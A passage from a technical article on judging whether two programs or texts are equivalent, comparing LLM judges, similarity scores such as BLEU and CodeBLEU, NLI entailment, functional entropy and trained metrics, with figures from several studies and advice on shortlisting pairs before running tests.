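An LLM judge reads both programs and can follow what each does, which probably explains its lead over the other metrics. But its score depends heavily on the prompt. Meeus and colleagues tried three. One, adapted from an earlier metric, asks for a similarity score based on grammatical structure. Another asks for a rating of semantic similarity with a category and a brief justification. Their own asks whether the two functions encode the same logic, including whether they would return the same outputs and handle edge cases alike. At a false positive rate of 1%, the judges found these shares of the equivalent pairs:

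| Prompt asks about | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical structure | 37% | 45% |
| Semantic similarity | 60% | 60% |
| Same logic | 68% | 58% |

Claude did little better than CodeBLEU with the first prompt, which isn't surprising because the question in that prompt isn't about behaviour. The gap between the other two prompts is small enough to be chance.

Different prompts also need different thresholds. With LLaMA, the faulty address builder scored 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80 under the three prompts, and the correct settings loader scored 0.87, 0.95 and 0.90. The correct function scored higher under every prompt, but a threshold of 0.88 would reject it under the first prompt and accept the faulty one under the second.

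For the other languages, Meeus and colleagues used only LLaMA as the judge. With the best prompt, it found between 26% (in Rust) and 41% (in Go) of the equivalent pairs, while BLEU found between 15% and 28%. With the prompt about logic, which had done well on the first Python collection, LLaMA found 11% in Rust, where BLEU found 18%. A judge is therefore usually better than a similarity score, but like any other metric it needs to be checked on the task at hand.

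### How well models decide equivalence

Other researchers have asked language models for a yes-or-no answer on whether two programs are equivalent. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best of these models, which are now old, was OpenAI's o3-mini. It was right 78.0% of the time, and asking models to reason step by step hardly helped.

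Some of the pairs were programs for graphics processors in which a compiler had rearranged the loops and memory use without changing the result. Of these, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs. It correctly rejected 90.5% of the others, but those were easy because they came from different original programs. When Li and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other, the model still called the programs equivalent. It relied too much on whether programs looked alike, both when accepting pairs and when rejecting them.

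*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five small edits to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable, adding code that never runs or reversing comparisons. Tests confirmed whether each edit changed the behaviour. On 4,500 pairs, Qwen3-235B judged equivalence correctly 99.69% of the time when given a worked example and asked to reason step by step. With the example alone, it was right 85.73% of the time. Reasoning clearly helped here, unlike on EquiBench, perhaps because the programs were short enough to trace line by line.

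The same study shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a judge. GPT-4.1-nano was right 55.49% of the time, not much better than guessing. But it accepted 11.64% of the equivalent pairs and only 0.67% of the others, so with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its acceptances were right, compared with about 53% of its rejections. The prompt included a worked example whose answer was "no", and removing it raised the model's acceptance rate for equivalent pairs to 31%.

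A model can also reach a correct verdict through poor reasoning. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% of pairs correctly, but when Saghatchian and colleagues asked it which edit had changed the behaviour, it chose correctly only 54.44% of the time.

Programs that people wrote independently are harder. Sun and colleagues paired solutions to programming contest problems in C++, Java and Python, counting two accepted solutions as equivalent and an accepted and a failed one as not. They report results for the two kinds of pair separately, which gives true and false positive rates. For pairs in the same language these were:

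| Model | Equivalent pairs accepted | Others wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 80–84% | 7–17% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50–60% | 29–35% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 97–98% |

Mistral-7B labeled nearly every pair in EquiBench as equivalent. Because the pairs are balanced, this gave it an accuracy of about 51%, close to what random guessing would give.

GPT-o4-mini did best on these pairs. On Python, it accepted 80% of the equivalent pairs and 7% of the non-equivalent pairs. But if only 1.97% of pairs were equivalent, as in the OLMo data, only about 19% of the pairs it accepted would be equivalent.

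The judge also did worse on harder problems. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83% to 54%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33%. An evaluator who sets up a judge on easy examples will therefore underestimate both kinds of error on hard ones. Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-o4-mini wrongly accepted more pairs when their CodeBLEU was higher, so a judge and a similarity score can make some of the same mistakes.

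Sun and colleagues asked GPT-o4-mini about each of 900 pairs three times, and its answers varied on 18% of them. It was wrong at least twice on 81 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were both wrong on 24 of those. The researchers examined 72 of the 81 cases by hand and traced 17 to problems with the labels used as correct answers.

Wang and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on proofs of equivalence. They first asked for a verdict in ordinary prose, and every model was right on at least 66% of tasks. Since every pair of programs was equivalent, these verdicts don't measure how often a model would accept a faulty program. The proofs provide some evidence on that, because when the models checked individual steps, they accepted 27 of 411 claims that a solver had refuted (6.6%).

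### Entailment and agreement between answers

Another way to compare two text outputs is to test for entailment, which means that one statement follows from another. The texts are equivalent in this sense if each entails the other. "The patient should not take the tablets with food or alcohol" entails "the patient should not take the tablets with food", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't mention alcohol. Checking only whether the first entails the second would miss that omission.

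Natural language inference (NLI) models do this check by labelling each ordered pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A good one should detect the missing "not" in the tablet sentence, which barely changes the cosine similarity. It might also reject the faithful paraphrase, because "should not" doesn't strictly entail "must not".

Researchers use two-way entailment to group a model's answers to a question by meaning, on the theory that answers which disagree are less likely to be correct. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested whether the same idea works for code. They had five models write an answer and ten further samples for each of 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the answers into clusters of equivalent programs. If *P*(*C*) is the share of answers in cluster *C*, the functional entropy is

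−Σ *P*(*C*) × log *P*(*C*)

The entropy of the groups of equivalent answers is 0 when all the answers are equivalent and rises as they split into more groups. With four answers, a split of three to one gives 0.56 (using natural logarithms), and four different answers give 1.39.

Bouchard and colleagues measured how well low entropy predicted that the original answer was correct, and compared this with the average cosine or CodeBLEU between that answer and the samples. The AUC, averaged over the five models, was:

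| Measure of agreement | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy (LLM judge) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.78 | 0.67 | not available |
| Cosine of code embeddings | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The judge did best in Python and SQL, but CodeBLEU did just as well in Java with much less computation. When an NLI model replaced the judge, the AUC was close to 0.5 in nearly every test, because the NLI model put almost all the programs in one cluster regardless of what they did. Two-way entailment with an ordinary NLI model therefore isn't suitable for code.

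These figures don't measure how well each method judges a single pair. If a model makes the same mistake eleven times, its eleven programs are equivalent but wrong, and even a perfect equivalence test would indicate high confidence in a wrong answer. The gap between the judge and cosine similarity might be larger or smaller in a direct test of equivalence.

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge's groupings against execution results. When the judge called programs equivalent, it was right 93% to 97% of the time, probably in part because one model's repeated answers to the same problem are often equivalent. It wrongly separated 10% to 18% of the Python answers, and possibly as many as 45% of the SQL ones. Using a smaller Gemini model as the judge changed the AUC by no more than 0.02, but GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07.

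### Metrics trained on test results

A trained metric can take less compute than a judge because it doesn't need a large language model for every pair. In *MATCH*, Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) trained a metric that compares a program with a written description of its task and needs no reference program. Separate encoders turn the description and the code into vectors. A further layer, trained on test results, adjusts both vectors before the metric takes their cosine. The training loss is 1 minus the cosine for a program that passes its tests, and the amount by which the cosine exceeds a chosen margin for one that fails. Unlike ordinary embedding training, this loss penalises a high cosine for a program that is on the right topic but doesn't work.

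The results were better than for untrained metrics. The first column below is the rank correlation with passing the tests on Python answers to HumanEval, and the second is the rank correlation with the share of tests passed on answers to MBPP problems:

| Metric | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CodeScore, without a reference program | not tested | 0.49 |
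| MATCH | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The MBPP column is the fairer comparison because CodeScore had also learned from test results, and MATCH beat it only narrowly there. On HumanEval, Ghoummaid and colleagues split the data at random. If answers to the same problem were in both the training and test sets, MATCH could have scored well partly by learning which problems the code-writing model usually solved.

MATCH also measures whether code satisfies a description, which is slightly different from whether two programs are equivalent. Two programs can both satisfy a description and still behave differently in cases it doesn't cover, such as an empty list. Two wrong programs can be equivalent to each other and both score low. Ghoummaid and colleagues also designed MATCH to be lenient, so it tends to give high scores to code with minor typos that a programmer can easily fix. An equivalence test should reject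 some of these typos, such as a `<` in place of a `>`.

A trained metric's accuracy also depends on the pairs it was trained on. CodeScore did well on data like its training set but poorly on LoCaL's near-copies. A metric like MATCH should be tested on near-copies too before anyone relies on it for edited code.

### Shortlisting before running the code

When execution is too slow for every pair, a cheaper score can pick out the pairs worth running. At two minutes each, testing all 4,510 pairs in the OLMo data takes about 150 hours of agent time. With the rates from the table of metrics, a first stage would change this as follows (leaving out the time for the first stage itself):

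| First stage | Pairs to run | Agent time | Equivalent pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,510 | 150 hours | 89 of 89 |
| BLEU, 10% false positives | 495 | 17 hours | 53 |
| Best LLM judge, 10% false positives | 516 | 17 hours | 74 |
| Best LLM judge, 1% false positives | 105 | 4 hours | 61 |

Execution then removes the non-equivalent pairs from the shortlist, so the first threshold can be much more lenient than one used for a final verdict. But execution can't recover an equivalent pair that the first stage rejected. With BLEU, 36 of the 89 equivalent pairs are lost this way. An evaluator should therefore set the first threshold by how many equivalent pairs it keeps, and occasionally run a random sample of the rejected pairs to check for equivalent ones.

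Embeddings are good for choosing which programs to run when most of the collection is about something else. In ExecRetrieval, the best embedding model always had the correct program among its top ten, even though it often ranked a faulty copy first. Running ten programs takes much less compute than running thousands.

Shortlisting by similarity works badly for refactorings and bug fixes. In Dristi and Dwyer's tests, mutants scored higher on average than correct rewrites, so raising the threshold would discard the correct rewrites first. For these changes, it makes more sense to start with a few quick tests, then try longer fuzzing or a proof on the rewrites that pass.

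Bouchard and colleagues suggest instead that a judge group the programs and that generated tests check only the uncertain cases. One way to find those cases is to ask the judge several times, since a changed answer is a sign of uncertainty. But GPT-o4-mini made some of the same mistakes every time, so a sample of its consistent verdicts needs testing too.

For text, a person has to do the second stage. Zaikis and colleagues found cosine similarity too weak to use for choosing which translations could skip that stage. A judge or an NLI model that checks for omissions and contradictions would make a better first stage, with reviewers reading everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes. If reviewers find serious errors in 6 of 200 sampled translations, the best estimate is that 3% of all passed translations have serious errors, and the publisher can decide whether that rate is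 acceptable for that kind of text.
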